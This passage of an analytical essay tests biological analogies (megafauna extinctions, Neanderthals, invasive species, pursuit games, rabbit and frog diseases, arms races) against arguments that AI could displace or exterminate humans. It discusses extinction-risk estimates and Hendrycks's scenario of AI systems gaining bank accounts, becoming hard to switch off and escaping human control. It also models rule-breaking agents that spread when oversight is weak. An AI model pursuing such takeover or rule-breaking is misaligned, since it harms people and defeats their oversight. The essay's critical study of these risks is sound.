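The main evidence that time mattered comes from Africa, where animals lived alongside human ancestors for millions of years while those ancestors slowly became better hunters. Paul Martin, who revived the hunting theory in the 1960s, suggested that African animals therefore had time to adjust, whereas animals in Australia and the Americas met skilled hunters without any preparation. This fits the pattern in the table. kpurens finds it hopeful because people who evolve alongside AI might be safer too.

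However, nobody has shown how the African animals adapted. Svenning and colleagues mention smaller bodies and faster breeding as possibilities, because species that people hunt today change in these ways. They also describe explanations in which the surviving animals did not adapt. The most vulnerable African species may have died out earlier. Africa's sabre-toothed cats disappeared more than 700,000 years ago, the variety of its largest plant-eaters began to decline even earlier, and its biggest tortoises died out before those of any other continent. Some researchers attribute these early losses to the climate, and others to human ancestors. Another possibility is that Africa's parasites and diseases, which had evolved along with humans, kept the number of hunters down.

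If early losses explain Africa's record, the hopeful reading is wrong. The animals alive in Africa today would be the ones that happened to be hard to exterminate, and a long shared history with humans would not have helped the others.

The long overlaps in the Americas raise a different difficulty, because they gave animals in many places a good deal of time to adapt. If a generation of elephants takes about 25 years, 10,000 years is 400 generations. At 2 per cent of a standard deviation per generation, a rate within Pagel and colleagues' limits for most species, a trait would move by eight standard deviations in that time. But people also improved their weapons and techniques through cultural evolution, and their numbers grew, so an animal that could cope with the first arrivals might not have coped with their descendants.

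Slow breeding may explain these extinctions better than a lack of time to adapt. In 2002 the ecologist Chris Johnson compared the traits of species that died out with those of species that survived. He found that slow breeders were at high risk whatever their size, and that large animals suffered most because they tend to breed slowly. The slow breeders that survived mostly lived in forests or trees, or were active at night, where people had trouble finding them. A mammoth could learn to run from people, but it could not produce a calf every year. The species probably died out because it could not make the change it needed, rather than because it adapted slowly.

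Prey naivety, the failure of animals to recognise or avoid a predator they have no history with, is the part of the problem that learning can solve. Joel Berger, Jon Swenson and Inga-Lill Persson studied it in moose in 2001. Hunters and farmers had removed bears and wolves from parts of Scandinavia and North America, and the predators were returning after 50 to 130 years. At first the moose were easy prey, and brown bears returning to parts of Scandinavia killed unusually many adults. But around Yellowstone, mothers that had lost calves to wolves became extremely sensitive to howling. The researchers concluded that the moose had adjusted within one generation, and that people need not fear that returning predators would wipe them out.

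This is good evidence against any model in which prey stay naive for centuries. It is weaker evidence about mammoths, because moose have a long evolutionary history with wolves. They may have been recovering a response that their ancestors had, which is probably easier than learning that a small, slow creature with a spear is dangerous. Moose could also replace the calves they lost while learning, since a cow that loses a calf can have another the next year. An animal that breeds once every four or five years can't replace many lost young.

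Humans are much less naive than moose, because they can act on a warning before anyone has been harmed. But recognising a predator did not save the species that bred too slowly to replace their losses.

### The Neanderthals

Unlike mammoths, which humans hunted for food, Neanderthals were rivals. They hunted many of the same animals as modern humans, made tools, used fire and probably lived in similar groups. They disappeared about 40,000 years ago, within several thousand years of modern humans spreading through Europe. If any extinction resembles what AI might do to people, this one seems the closest. Researchers have modeled it in several ways and reached different conclusions about whether modern humans needed any advantage to replace Neanderthals.

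William Gilpin, Marcus Feldman and Kenichi Aoki (2016) added a level of culture for each species to the Lotka-Volterra competition equations. In their model, a larger population can sustain more culture, and more culture allows a larger population. Because of this feedback, a small group of modern humans with better culture, or a better ability to learn, can eliminate a larger Neanderthal population. They found this outcome more likely when populations grow faster than culture changes, or when a gap in culture directly makes competition harsher. Rapid learning is therefore a possible defence, because if culture changes slowly, the group that is behind has less chance to catch up before its numbers collapse.

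Oren Kolodny and Marcus Feldman (2017) showed that modern humans could have replaced the Neanderthals without being better at anything. Imagine that Europe has room for 100 bands, and that from time to time a random band dies out and another random band splits in two to fill its place. If ten bands are modern humans, the rest are Neanderthals, and nobody enters or leaves, modern humans end up with all 100 places in 10 per cent of cases and Neanderthals in the other 90 per cent. Now suppose that a new band of modern humans occasionally arrives from Africa, while no new Neanderthals arrive. If modern humans die out in Europe, later arrivals can re-establish them, but Neanderthals who die out cannot return, so given enough time modern humans are certain to replace them.

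Kolodny and Feldman proposed migration and random drift as the default explanation for modern humans replacing Neanderthals, and found that the evidence could not rule it out for a wide range of assumptions. They did not claim that modern humans had no advantage, only that replacement alone does not prove one. Their model also suggests that a steady supply of migrants can matter as much as ability. AI could have a similar supply, because developers can always release more copies.

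Axel Timmermann (2020), a climate scientist, simulated Neanderthals and modern humans competing for food and interbreeding on a map with a changing climate. Sudden swings in climate did not eliminate the simulated Neanderthals. He obtained a realistic extinction only when he made modern humans considerably better at exploiting scarce food. This supports a competitive advantage and counts against climate as the main cause. But Timmermann chose the size of that advantage to match the known outcome, and nobody can measure it independently. All of these are models of a single event, so many different explanations could fit.

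A comment under the post by kpurens extends the argument from Neanderthals to every other two-legged human relative of the past seven million years. The commenter writes that "we" outcompeted them all and predicts that humans facing an ecologically competitive AI would probably share the fate of *Ardipithecus*, *Paranthropus* and *Homo habilis*. These are poor examples, because all three disappeared hundreds of thousands of years or more before *Homo sapiens* existed. Neanderthals did not vanish completely, since most people outside Africa get 1 or 2 per cent of their DNA from them.

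### Most introduced species do not take over

Biologists have collected data on real invasions that can be used to check the comparison of AI with an invasive species. According to a rule of thumb that Mark Williamson and Alastair Fitter published in 1996, about one imported species in ten escapes into the wild, one in ten of those establishes a lasting population, and one in ten of those becomes a pest, or about one import in a thousand.

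The rule underestimates how often introduced vertebrates become invasive. Jonathan Jeschke and David Strayer (2005) studied freshwater fish, birds and mammals that people had moved between Europe and North America. About half of the introduced species became established, and about half of those spread, so about one in four became invasive. Introductions also succeed more often when people release more individuals and try more times. Companies release AI systems in enormous numbers and keep replacing them with better ones, so the frequent failure of small animal introductions gives little reason to expect that AI systems would fail too.

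A successful invader's effect on native species depends mostly on whether it eats them. The brown tree snake, which reached Guam around the time of the Second World War, wiped out most of the island's native forest birds. Introduced plants, which mainly compete with native ones, have done much less harm. Dov Sax and Steven Gaines (2008) noted that about 2,000 introduced plant species now grow wild in New Zealand, roughly as many as the native ones, yet only a few native plant species have died out. A competitor usually leaves its rivals some resource or habitat that it uses less well, while a predator can pursue its prey wherever the prey lives.

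By this standard, the large-animal extinctions are better evidence about predation than about competition. Mammoths and ground sloths were mainly food for humans, although kpurens suggests that the victims were mostly direct or indirect competitors. Sabre-toothed cats did compete with people for prey and may have died out because that prey became scarce. AI systems don't prey on people for food, so they lack the mechanism involved in the cases with the highest death tolls.

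Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, answers this objection by arguing that hunting, disease and overharvesting are all ways in which a species uses its surroundings "without regard to neighboring species". A powerful AI might do the same by other means. This describes the worry reasonably well but is too broad to support an estimate. Introduced plant-eaters also use their surroundings without regard to their neighbours, yet in the island bird data that Freitas-Groff uses, they caused no measurable increase in extinctions, while introduced predators did. The closest match for an AI that takes over land and energy is probably the way people now clear habitat for farms and cities, which has threatened many species that nobody hunts.

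### From extinct animals to a probability

Freitas-Groff uses these cases to estimate the extinction risk from AI. He considers reference classes, meaning groups of past events that the arrival of AI might belong to, and takes the share of events in each class that ended in extinction as a starting estimate. He calls the exercise rough and expects people to adjust the results. The table shows some of his estimates for newly capable species.

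| What is counted | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Genera of large animals that died out soon after humans arrived | 67% |
| Species of large animals that died out soon after humans arrived | 50% |
| Living mammal species expected to die out within 100 years | 15.9% |
| Large-animal species lost, averaged over the eight great ape species | 6.25% |
| Added risk to a bird species from each mammal predator that people introduce | 0.58% |
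| Large-animal species lost, averaged over 450 primate species | 0.11% |
| Added risk to a bird species from each mammal plant-eater that people introduce | 0% |

Excluding the zero, the highest figure is about 600 times the lowest. The 50 per cent, 6.25 per cent and 0.11 per cent figures all come from the same extinctions and differ only in what Freitas-Groff divides by. The 50 per cent figure estimates how likely a large animal species was to die out after humans arrived. The two lower figures estimate how much extinction an intelligent species causes on average, and they include gorillas and monkeys, which as far as he knows have not exterminated any species.

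The better starting point depends on what one expects AI to be like. Someone who expects it to exceed humans as humans exceed other animals will see little reason to average in the gorillas. On the other hand, being cleverer than other species has rarely been enough to control them. Freitas-Groff cites the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's remark that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to them. The deeper problem is that the 50 per cent figure is based on many victims but only one newcomer, humans, so we can't use it to estimate how often a newcomer of this kind is destructive.

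The same difficulty appears among human relatives. Scientists have placed perhaps eighteen species besides our own in the genus *Homo*. If the Neanderthals are the only likely victims of modern humans, the share eliminated is about 6 per cent. If one counts only the species still alive when modern humans were spreading across the world, such as the Neanderthals, the Denisovans of Asia and the small *Homo floresiensis* of Indonesia, all are extinct, though nobody knows how many of them modern humans eliminated.

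A much wider reference class gives a much lower estimate of extinction risk. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* looks at species extinctions in general and at disasters that killed a large share of humanity. Freitas-Groff's collected figures include a yearly extinction risk of about one in a million for a typical mammal species, or 0.005 per cent over fifty years. But most mammals in that class never met anything like a human hunter, so the figure mainly describes the risk without a capable newcomer.

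Freitas-Groff also has to convert thousands of years into decades. In one method he assumes that AI would act no faster than a biological species, and the classes based on humans then imply almost no risk in the first fifty years. In the other he measures time in computations. He estimates a roughly 25 per cent chance that within ten years of its arrival superhuman AI will have performed as many computations as all humans had by the time of the large-animal extinctions, and he treats fifty years as long enough. This second method builds the speed premise into the estimate. But the mammoths' decline took centuries because people were few, travelled on foot and killed a small share of the herds each year, not because hunters thought slowly. More computation would speed up an AI takeover only if the takeover were limited by thinking rather than by something like building power stations.

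For the first fifty years, his estimates for newly capable species have an ordinary weighted average of 6.7 per cent but a geometric average, which gives less influence to the few high figures, of 0.5 per cent. When he adds other classes, such as past inventions and product defects, his starting estimates for human extinction by 2070 range from one in 10,000 to one in six.

He estimates that AI would come to control between 5 and 60 per cent of present human resources, with averages of 16 to 26 per cent. His averages for extinction are lower, at 0.03 to 4 per cent. He bases the control estimates partly on how much land humans use and how far wild populations have fallen. Most species that lost ground to people have survived, but often in a poor position. Svenning and colleagues calculate that about 47 per cent of living mammal species weighing 10 kilograms or more are vulnerable or endangered.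 In Europe, however, the grey wolf and the bison have multiplied since the 1960s, largely because people became more willing to tolerate them.

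## Does the faster side always win a contest of pursuit and evasion?

Arguments about AI often confuse how much an individual could do in one encounter with how quickly a population adapts. A cheetah is fast in the first sense because it covers a lot of ground in a single chase, while an influenza virus is fast in the second because its population changes a great deal from one winter to the next. Hendrycks's comparison of microprocessors with neurons is about the first kind of speed, and his comparison of AI systems with fruit flies is about the second. A species can have one kind without the other, as cheetahs do when they easily outrun impalas but don't breed any faster.

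Neither faster movement nor faster evolution guarantees a win. In a chase, a slower animal can escape by turning more sharply or timing its moves well. Slow-breeding species have also survived diseases that evolve thousands of times faster than they do, although some diseases have wiped out their hosts.

### When a slower runner can escape

On open ground, if both sides can turn freely, the pursuer catches the evader if and only if the pursuer is faster. *An Asymmetric Version of the Two Car Pursuit-Evasion Game* cites this as a classical result. But animals and vehicles can't turn on the spot, and faster ones usually need more room to turn.

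In 1974 the biologist Howard Howland worked out when sharper turning makes up for lower speed. He imagined a predator closing in on its prey from directly behind. At some point the prey swerves, and the predator swerves after it. Koopmans, de Roos and Martin (2026), in *The allometry of vertebrate pursuit predation*, give his condition for the prey to be able to escape:

V(e)/V(p) > √(R(e)/R(p))

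Here V(e) and V(p) are the speeds of the evader and the pursuer, and R(e) and R(p) are the radii of their tightest turns.

Suppose a predator runs at 20 metres per second and needs a radius of 40 metres to turn. Prey that runs at 14 metres per second, 70 per cent as fast, can escape if its turning radius is below 19.6 metres, 49 per cent of the predator's. Prey that runs half as fast as the predator needs a radius below 10 metres. Speed squared divided by turning radius is sideways acceleration, so the prey can escape if it can accelerate sideways harder than the predator. It also has to time the turn well, because the predator can correct for an early turn and will catch the prey before a late one.

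Koopmans and colleagues applied this condition to pairs of vertebrate predators and prey. On land, the grip of the feet limits sideways acceleration about equally for large and small animals, so an average predator and its prey are evenly matched. In air and water, the larger animal's extra speed usually outweighs its wider turns, so most prey should lose. *Predator versus prey* similarly finds that Eleonora's falcon usually wins against the species the study considers.

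In the wild, however, most chases fail. In one set of observations, two kinds of predatory reef fish caught their prey in only 4 per cent of attacks, although the model gives them a large advantage. Koopmans and colleagues attribute the difference to reaction time. The predator in Howland's model responds instantly, but a real one needs 20 to 200 milliseconds to see the prey turn and begin its own turn. When they added a 50-millisecond delay to the model, every prey animal in their data had a window in which a turn would save it. This window typically lasted about a second on land and in the air, but usually less than a tenth of a second in water.

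This result is less comforting for humans than it first seems, because the prey's advantage comes from the predator's slow reactions, and software can react much faster than an animal. Without that delay, most flying and swimming prey in the model can't get away.

### The homicidal chauffeur

In 1951, Rufus Isaacs, a mathematician at the American research institute RAND, posed the best-known problem about speed and turning. A driver tries to run over a pedestrian in an endless, empty car park. The car is faster but has a minimum turning radius, while the pedestrian can change direction at will. The car catches the pedestrian if it comes within a fixed distance, called the capture radius.

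Robertson, in *The Homicidal Chauffeur and Other Games*, sketches the solution. Take the car's speed and its turning radius as 1, let the pedestrian's speed be v, and let θ be the angle whose sine is v. The driver can always catch the pedestrian if the capture radius c satisfies

c > θ sin θ + cos θ − 1

If c is smaller than this, the pedestrian can escape forever, unless he starts too close to the car to get out of its way. For a slow pedestrian the right-hand side is roughly v²/2, so halving his speed cuts the required capture radius to about a quarter. The table gives the results for a car with a turning radius of 10 metres.

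| Pedestrian's speed as a share of the car's | Capture radius above which the driver always wins |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.05 m |
| 25% | 0.31 m |
| 50% | 1.28 m |
| 75% | 2.97 m |
| 90% | 4.44 m |

If the car hits anyone within 0.9 metres of its centre, a pedestrian can escape only by running faster than about 42 per cent of the car's speed. He does this by stepping into the area inside the car's tightest turn, where the driver can't reach him directly. The driver has to pull away and come back, and the pedestrian then repeats the move.

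A slow evader can also survive because the pursuer cannot go everywhere. Robertson describes a woman in a rowing boat on a circular lake, with a villain on the shore who runs four times as fast as she rows. She can outrun him on land, so she escapes if she reaches the shore before he gets to her landing point. If the lake has a radius of 100 metres, she first rows in a circle 23 metres from the centre. She completes this circle faster than he can run around the lake, so eventually he is on the opposite side from her. She then rows the remaining 77 metres straight to the shore, while he can run only 308 of the 314 metres he needs to cover.

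The solution depends on details like these. Merz (1971), in *The Homicidal Chauffeur*, found more than twenty forms of it, depending on the speeds, the capture radius and how tightly the car can turn. He also noted that the game assumes both players know each other's position and abilities exactly and react without delay. Mahapatra, Jha and colleagues (2025), in *Deception in Asymmetric Information Homicidal Chauffeur Game*, let the evader hide its top speed. From some starting positions, an evader that moved slowly at first and then sped up lasted longer than one that ran at top speed from the start, but from others the deception didn't help.

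Robertson's condition is a theorem about idealised players. It shows that a slower evader can sometimes survive indefinitely, but it gives no way to work out a "turning radius" for an AI system or a society.

### Lions, cheetahs and their prey

Wilson, Hubel and colleagues (2018), in *Biomechanics of predator–prey arms race in lion, zebra, cheetah and impala*, compared wild predators and prey in Botswana by fitting 28 animals with collars that recorded position and acceleration. They collected data on more than 220,000 strides. The speeds in the table are close to the fastest each species commonly used.

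| | Cheetah and impala | Lion and zebra |
|---|---|---|
| Predator's speed | 19.9 m/s | 13.9 m/s |
| Prey's speed | 13.8 m/s | 10.6 m/s |
| Predator's advantage in speeding up | 50% | 24% |
| Predator's advantage in slowing down | 73% | 70% |
| Predator's advantage in turning | 15% | 10% |

The predators were better at everything, including turning, so by Howland's condition alone the prey should lose. Wilson and colleagues simulated the last two strides of a hunt to see how the prey gets away. The simulated predator could respond only to what the prey had done one stride earlier. Prey running near its top speed was easy to catch, because it couldn't speed up further and the predator could guess where it would go. Prey that ran more slowly could turn in a smaller circle and had more directions to choose from. The wild animals also rarely ran at top speed.

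The simulated predators needed their advantage over prey just to catch enough food. When Wilson and colleagues cut a predator's performance to less than about 80 per cent of its real level, the number of hunts it needed per kill rose steeply. Natural selection can therefore produce a predator that clearly outperforms its prey and still often fails to catch it.

A slower pursuer can also win. Lionfish swim more slowly than the damselfish they eat, but follow them persistently until one stops paying attention. *Optimal locomotor strategy for predator avoidance in fish prey* (Peterson and McHenry, 2026) modelled earlier experiments in which 82 per cent of encounters ended with the lionfish striking. The damselfish were in a tank 1.2 metres across, so they could not leave. In the model, damselfish that faced a faster predator survived best by swimming towards it, because it turned too slowly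 to follow them.

Predators can also improve between chases. *Responsive robotic prey reveal how predators adapt to predictability in escape tactics* describes experiments in which fish hunted robot-controlled artificial prey. When the prey fled in a predictable direction, the fish learned to adjust their approach before the prey fled. Here the outcome depends on how fast the predator learns as well as how fast it swims.

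### Running to stay in the same place

In an evolutionary arms race, each side's adaptation selects for a counter-adaptation in the other. If gazelles become faster, the slowest lions go hungry, and if lions become faster, they catch the slowest gazelles. Both may get faster for thousands of generations while lions catch gazelles no more or less often than before.

This idea is usually called the Red Queen hypothesis. The biologist Leigh Van Valen named it in 1973 after the character in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass* who tells Alice that she must run as fast as she can to stay where she is. He had found that a group of related species was about as likely to die out when it was old as when it was young. If half the genera in a family disappear within ten million years, about half of the remainder disappear in the next ten million. This is surprising if species get better at surviving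 over time. Van Valen suggested that species do adapt, but that their competitors, predators and parasites adapt as well, so their chances of survival stay the same.

Later work has challenged Van Valen's observation that extinction rates are constant. Seth Finnegan and colleagues (2008), for example, found that young genera of sea animals were more likely to die out than old ones. The best evidence for the Red Queen, his explanation for the pattern, comes from other research. Ellen Decaestecker and colleagues (2007) revived water fleas and a bacterial parasite from layers of mud in a Belgian pond. Parasites infected water fleas from their own period more often than water fleas from earlier or later layers. The parasite had kept adapting to its current hosts, and the hosts had kept changing, but neither had eliminated the other.

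Richard Dawkins and John Krebs (1979) asked which side of an arms race should be under stronger selection. They took their answer, which they called the life-dinner principle, from one of Aesop's fables, in which the rabbit runs faster than the fox because the rabbit is running for its life and the fox only for its dinner. Suppose that foxes catch rabbits in two out of ten chases. A mutation that lowers a rabbit's risk to one in ten saves one life per ten chases. A mutation that raises a fox's success to three in ten gains it one meal over the same number of chases. Selection favors the rabbit's mutation more strongly because a fox that misses a meal can still breed, while a dead rabbit can't.

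The principle concerns the strength of selection and does not imply that prey will be better athletes than their predators, so it is compatible with the measurements of lions and cheetahs. Prey also need to digest grass, travel to water and save energy, and they can survive with less speed because they choose when to turn.

Dawkins and Krebs described an exception for rare predators. Most of their prey never meet them, so selection to resist them is weak even though every meeting may be fatal. An anglerfish, for example, dangles a lure that looks like food. Small fish could evolve to ignore such lures, but they would miss many real meals to avoid an enemy they rarely meet. The life-dinner asymmetry can also be reversed. Some North American newts contain a strong poison, so a garter snake that attacks one may be the side that risks its life. Charles Hanifin and colleagues (2008) found that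 the snakes had won this arms race in about a third of the places they studied, although newts still lived there. The snakes in those places had become so resistant that even the most poisonous local newts posed little danger to them.

Peter Abrams, an ecologist, argued in 1986 that people had relied too much on the analogy of an arms race between predators and prey. In his models, predators often had no reason to improve when their prey did, and sometimes they did better by putting less effort into catching it.

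The life-dinner principle, which says that the side with more to lose adapts faster, doesn't establish that humans will adapt faster than AI. The principle depends on many separate contests in which some rabbits die and others survive to breed. If humans as a whole lost a decisive contest, nobody would be left to adapt. The anglerfish may be a better comparison for a rare catastrophe, because people get little practice at avoiding something that hasn't happened before. It is also unclear which side has more to lose, since an AI variant that people delete for misbehaving has its survival at stake too.

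### How slow breeders survive fast diseases

A bacterium that divides every half hour goes through about 440,000 generations in one human generation. If the faster adapter always won, bacteria would have eliminated humans and every other large animal long ago.

One reason they haven't is that large animals have immune systems that also adapt quickly. When a person catches an infection, some of the cells that make antibodies multiply and mutate. The body keeps the ones whose antibodies bind best to the pathogen, and within weeks its antibodies are much better. This is selection among cells, so it needs no change in the genes that people pass on to their children. People also respond quickly through science, for example by updating influenza vaccines as the virus changes.

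People might similarly use AI systems to detect and counter harmful ones. That would give people some of their opponents' speed, but only if the defending systems actually worked for them.

Another reason is that a disease may depend on the animals it infects. Two outbreaks illustrate how much this matters.

### A virus that needed its rabbits

In 1950 Australia released the myxoma virus to control its European rabbits, introduced in the nineteenth century. The virus causes a mild skin disease in the South American rabbits it came from, but it killed more than 99 per cent of the European rabbits it infected. By a common estimate, Australia's rabbit population fell from about 600 million to 100 million in two years.

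Both sides then changed quickly. The virologist Frank Fenner and his colleagues tested wild strains of the virus on laboratory rabbits and found that, within a few years, the most common strains killed between 70 and 95 per cent of them. The rabbits also became more resistant. Ian Marshall and Fenner infected young wild rabbits with a standard strain, which killed about 90 per cent of those whose ancestors had never been exposed to the disease, but only about a quarter of those from a population that had been through seven epidemics.

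The deadliest strains became less common because they killed rabbits too quickly. Mosquitoes and fleas carry the virus from the skin of live, sick rabbits, so a strain stops spreading when its host dies. Suppose one strain passes to 0.5 new rabbits a day and kills its host in 10 days, so each infection leads to five more. A milder strain that passes to 0.3 rabbits a day but lets its host live for 25 days leads to 7.5 more, so it becomes the more common one. A strain that is too mild also spreads less, because the rabbit recovers before the virus has spread far. The virus therefore settled at a lower but still high level of deadliness.

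The rabbits' recovery is a clear case of evolutionary rescue. Joel Alves and colleagues (2019) compared DNA from modern rabbits with DNA from museum specimens collected before the epidemics, and found that many of the same gene variants had become more common in Australia, Britain and France. Most of these variants existed before the virus arrived, which Orr and Unckless found makes rescue more likely.

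As wild rabbits became more resistant, however, the virus apparently evolved stronger ways of suppressing their immune systems rather than simply continuing to get milder. Peter Kerr and colleagues (2017) tested Australian strains from the 1990s on laboratory rabbits whose ancestors had never faced the disease. Many of the animals died quickly, with symptoms like septic shock and collapsed immune defences.

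A second rabbit disease shows that a virus can need a host without needing it to stay alive. Rabbit haemorrhagic disease virus, which escaped from an Australian research site in 1995, usually kills within a few days, but flies can carry it from dead rabbits to live ones. Killing quickly therefore hinders its spread much less, and it has remained extremely deadly. Peter Elsworth and colleagues (2014) found evidence that it had even become deadlier as rabbits evolved resistance.

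### A fungus with other hosts

The chytrid fungus *Batrachochytrium dendrobatidis* infects the skin of frogs and other amphibians. It upsets the balance of salts in their blood and can stop their hearts. Ben Scheele and colleagues (2019) concluded that over about fifty years it had contributed to the decline of at least 501 amphibian species, roughly 6.5 per cent of those known, including 90 presumed extinct in the wild. Of the species that had declined, 12 per cent showed signs of recovery and 39 per cent were still declining.

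Biologists dispute these figures. Max Lambert and colleagues (2020) argued that the data and methods were too weak to attribute 501 declines to the fungus, and that the number of affected species remains unknown. Scheele and colleagues replied that their critics had used too narrow a standard of evidence. Many of the declines happened in the 1980s, before anyone had identified the fungus, so direct evidence may never be available for some species.

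Researchers dispute how many species the fungus harmed, but there is little doubt that it can devastate frogs. Karen Lips and colleagues were already monitoring amphibians at El Copé in Panama when the fungus arrived in 2004, and they recorded mass deaths within months. For the comparison with AI, a few well-documented extinctions would be enough to show that a fast-adapting disease can eliminate its hosts.

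A disease with only one host usually spreads poorly once that host becomes rare. If each sick animal infects five others in a full population, and each animal's contacts fall in proportion to the population, it infects fewer than one once the population drops below a fifth of its original size. The outbreak then fades and leaves some survivors. This protection disappears if the disease can live in another species. Francisca de Castro and Benjamin Bolker (2005) reviewed the mechanisms by which diseases cause extinction and found that the most commonly reported were a small initial population and other hosts that sustain the disease.

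The common eastern froglet is one such host for the fungus. It often carries the fungus yet remains abundant, and it shares its habitat with the southern corroboree frog, an Australian mountain species that has almost disappeared from the wild. The froglets keep infecting the corroboree frogs, however few are left. Other food sustained Alroy's simulated mammoth hunters in much the same way.

Frogs can sometimes adapt too. Jamie Voyles and colleagues (2018) studied several species in Panama that had begun to recover. The fungus was still as dangerous as it had been during the first outbreak, so the recovery depended on changes in the frogs, whose skin secretions had become better at stopping it.

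The two cases suggest that a fast adapter is more constrained when it needs a living host than when it has an alternative. An AI population that relied on people for electricity, chips and repairs would be more like myxoma, while one that could get these from robots and automated factories would be more like the fungus in the froglets.

The hopeful half of this comparison also has limits. Selection made myxoma milder because many strains were competing for rabbits, and a single AI system with no rivals would face no such selection. It would have to spare people because it foresaw that it needed them. Myxoma also became milder only after about five in six of Australia's rabbits had died, and rabbits can replace their losses far faster than humans can. Myxoma needs large numbers of rabbits, but an AI system might need only a few thousand technicians, and its dependence on them would not protect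 everyone else.

### Arms races between programs

Computer scientists have used arms races to improve programs since at least 1990, when Daniel Hillis evolved some to sort lists of sixteen numbers. When he tested them on ordinary lists, the best program needed 65 comparisons. He then let the test lists evolve too, rewarding those that exposed faults in the programs. These changing opponents improved the programs, and the best now needed 61 comparisons, one more than the best method people had found.

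Dave Cliff and Geoffrey Miller (1995) ran into a practical version of the Red Queen problem when they evolved simulated robots that chased and fled from each other. If both sides improve, the pursuers may catch their prey just as often as before, so a researcher can't tell from the score alone whether anything has changed. Cliff and Miller suggested testing new pursuers against evaders from earlier generations. The same difficulty could affect people who judge AI safety by how often their defences fail. A steady failure rate could mean that neither side is improving or that both attackers and defenders are improving quickly.

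In 2019 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek over hundreds of millions of games. The hiders learned to barricade themselves in with boxes. The seekers learned to climb over the barricades with ramps, so the hiders learned to lock the ramps in place before the seekers could move. The seekers then learned to climb onto a box and ride it across the floor, which the designers had not expected. The hiders then locked the boxes too. The agents learned by trial and error, not by natural selection. The experiment was an early demonstration that competition can produce abilities nobody designed, though both sides used the same learning method and could practise for as long as the experiment lasted.

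In the more recent *Digital Red Queen* (2026), Akarsh Kumar and colleagues used a language model to write and evolve small programs for Core War, a game in which programs try to crash each other inside a simulated computer. Each new program had to beat all of its predecessors. Over many rounds, the programs became better at beating programs written by people, including ones they had not faced during training. Separate runs also tended to produce similar strategies.

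None of these experiments tests whether a fast-adapting AI would displace humans. They include no human population that learns, makes laws or controls the power supply, and the losing side doesn't lose its food or its place in the world. Applying results from pursuit games, rabbits and frogs to human displacement is an analogy that nobody has tested. A closer experiment would let one side adapt a thousand times as often as the other, vary how much the faster side depends on the slower one, and record when the slower side survives.

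## Do AI systems evolve in the sense the argument needs?

Viruses, rabbits and frogs reproduce by themselves, but companies decide which AI systems to train, copy, sell and retire. The version of the displacement argument with many competing systems therefore has to explain why selection by people would produce AI that harms people. Hendrycks, who defends this version, and his main critics agree that AI development can meet the textbook conditions for natural selection, but they disagree about how much we can infer from this about AI systems' behavior.

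### Lewontin's three conditions

In 1970, Lewontin gave variation, heredity and differences in reproduction as the conditions for natural selection. These conditions don't require genes or even living things, so they can apply to languages, recipes or software.

Hendrycks expects AI to meet all three conditions. He predicts that companies will create variation by giving their agents different tasks and limits. Later systems will resemble earlier ones because companies will modify their own successful systems and copy the designs of more successful rivals. Some designs will spread while others disappear. He argues that if we know what selection favours, we can predict some traits of future AI without knowing how it will work, just as people predicted eclipses before they fully understood gravity.

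In their detailed 2025 reply, *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AI development can satisfy Lewontin's conditions but think that this implies very little. A population can satisfy them even if a person chooses every parent by hand, as in dog breeding. Much of the market for consumer goods also satisfies them, because new products descend from older ones and customers decide which lines continue.

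### From selection to selfishness

Hendrycks's second premise is that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. But animals do help relatives, who share many of their genes, and others who are likely to return the favour. Hendrycks argues that these mechanisms would probably fail between people and AI systems that surpass them at everything. AI systems share no genes with people, and they would gain little from helping someone with nothing useful to offer in return.

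He tells a story, which he labels speculative, about how competition could lead there. At first, people check an AI system's work carefully. After months without a mistake they stop, because checking costs money. They also give the system vaguer tasks, a bank account and the power to hire and fire. Companies that refuse fall behind. Some systems become part of power grids or financial markets, which makes them hard to switch off. Eventually AI systems develop the next generation, and people have little influence over what it is like.

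The pressure in this story is plausible, but its direction depends on how often people catch misbehaviour and what they do about it. Suppose that 1 per cent of business agents break the rules when it pays, and that their higher profits lead companies to run 10 per cent more copies of them in each generation, relative to honest agents. If nobody catches them, their share rises to about 6 per cent after 20 generations. If customers and regulators catch and withdraw a fifth of them in every generation, it falls below 0.1 per cent. The rule-breakers spread only if people catch and withdraw fewer than about 9 per cent of them per generation. Lewontin's conditions hold in both cases, so meeting them isn't enough to predict whether rule-breakers will spread.

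### Darwinian by degrees

Boudry and Friederich use a framework from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who argued in 2009 that populations can be more or less Darwinian. Lewontin's conditions are only a minimum. For example, a growing empire meets them poorly because it has no clear moment of reproduction. The table compares a typical Darwinian population with AI development on the features that matter most for the dispute.

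| Feature | Typical Darwinian population | AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | Accurate, with occasional small errors | Nearly exact, so new variants may come mainly from deliberate changes |
| Inheritance | From one or two parents | From many sources, including rival companies |
| Size of changes | Mostly small | Sometimes a complete redesign |
| Source of variation | Undirected mutation and recombination | Partly engineers' ideas about what will work |
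| Selection | Nobody chooses | Developers, customers and regulators choose |

Natural selection builds complex traits by accumulating small changes within a lineage. If companies keep copying one another's improvements, the lineages of their AI systems mix, and Boudry and Friederich think natural selection then has less effect. This is one of their weaker points, because bacteria also take genes from unrelated bacteria, as Boudry and Friederich acknowledge, and this helps bacteria become resistant to antibiotics. In Open Forum's *The evolution of AI*, the evolutionary biologist Rob Brooks relays the suggestion that AI could similarly find and add whatever code it needed to survive and replicate.

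They put most weight on the last row. A breeder who keeps only the tame animals will end up with tame animals, even if all the variation among them arose by chance. Engineers who understand their systems can also steer the variation, but what they choose to keep matters more.

### Domesticated and feral

Biologists usually call animals domesticated if people control their reproduction. By this standard, house cats are only partly domesticated, since most choose their own mates. Animals that escape human control and breed without it have gone feral.

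Owners or the authorities often kill domestic dogs that attack people, or may prevent them from breeding. Over many generations, people have produced meek, obedient breeds. This is natural selection by Lewontin's definition, yet it produced the opposite of what Hendrycks expects from natural selection. Boudry and Friederich conclude that he switches between two meanings of the term. He uses the minimal definition to show that AI will undergo natural selection, but relies on the effects of blind selection, where nobody chooses, to show that AI will be selfish. In an appendix, Hendrycks sets aside the difference between natural and artificial selection on the grounds that it has little theoretical importance in biology. But predicting whether an animal will be aggressive requires knowing which kind of selection produced it.

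This objection defeats the general claim that selection favours selfishness. It does not show that AI will be safe, and Boudry and Friederich don't claim it does. People have also bred dogs to fight, and an army could develop AI systems for killing while keeping full control over their reproduction.

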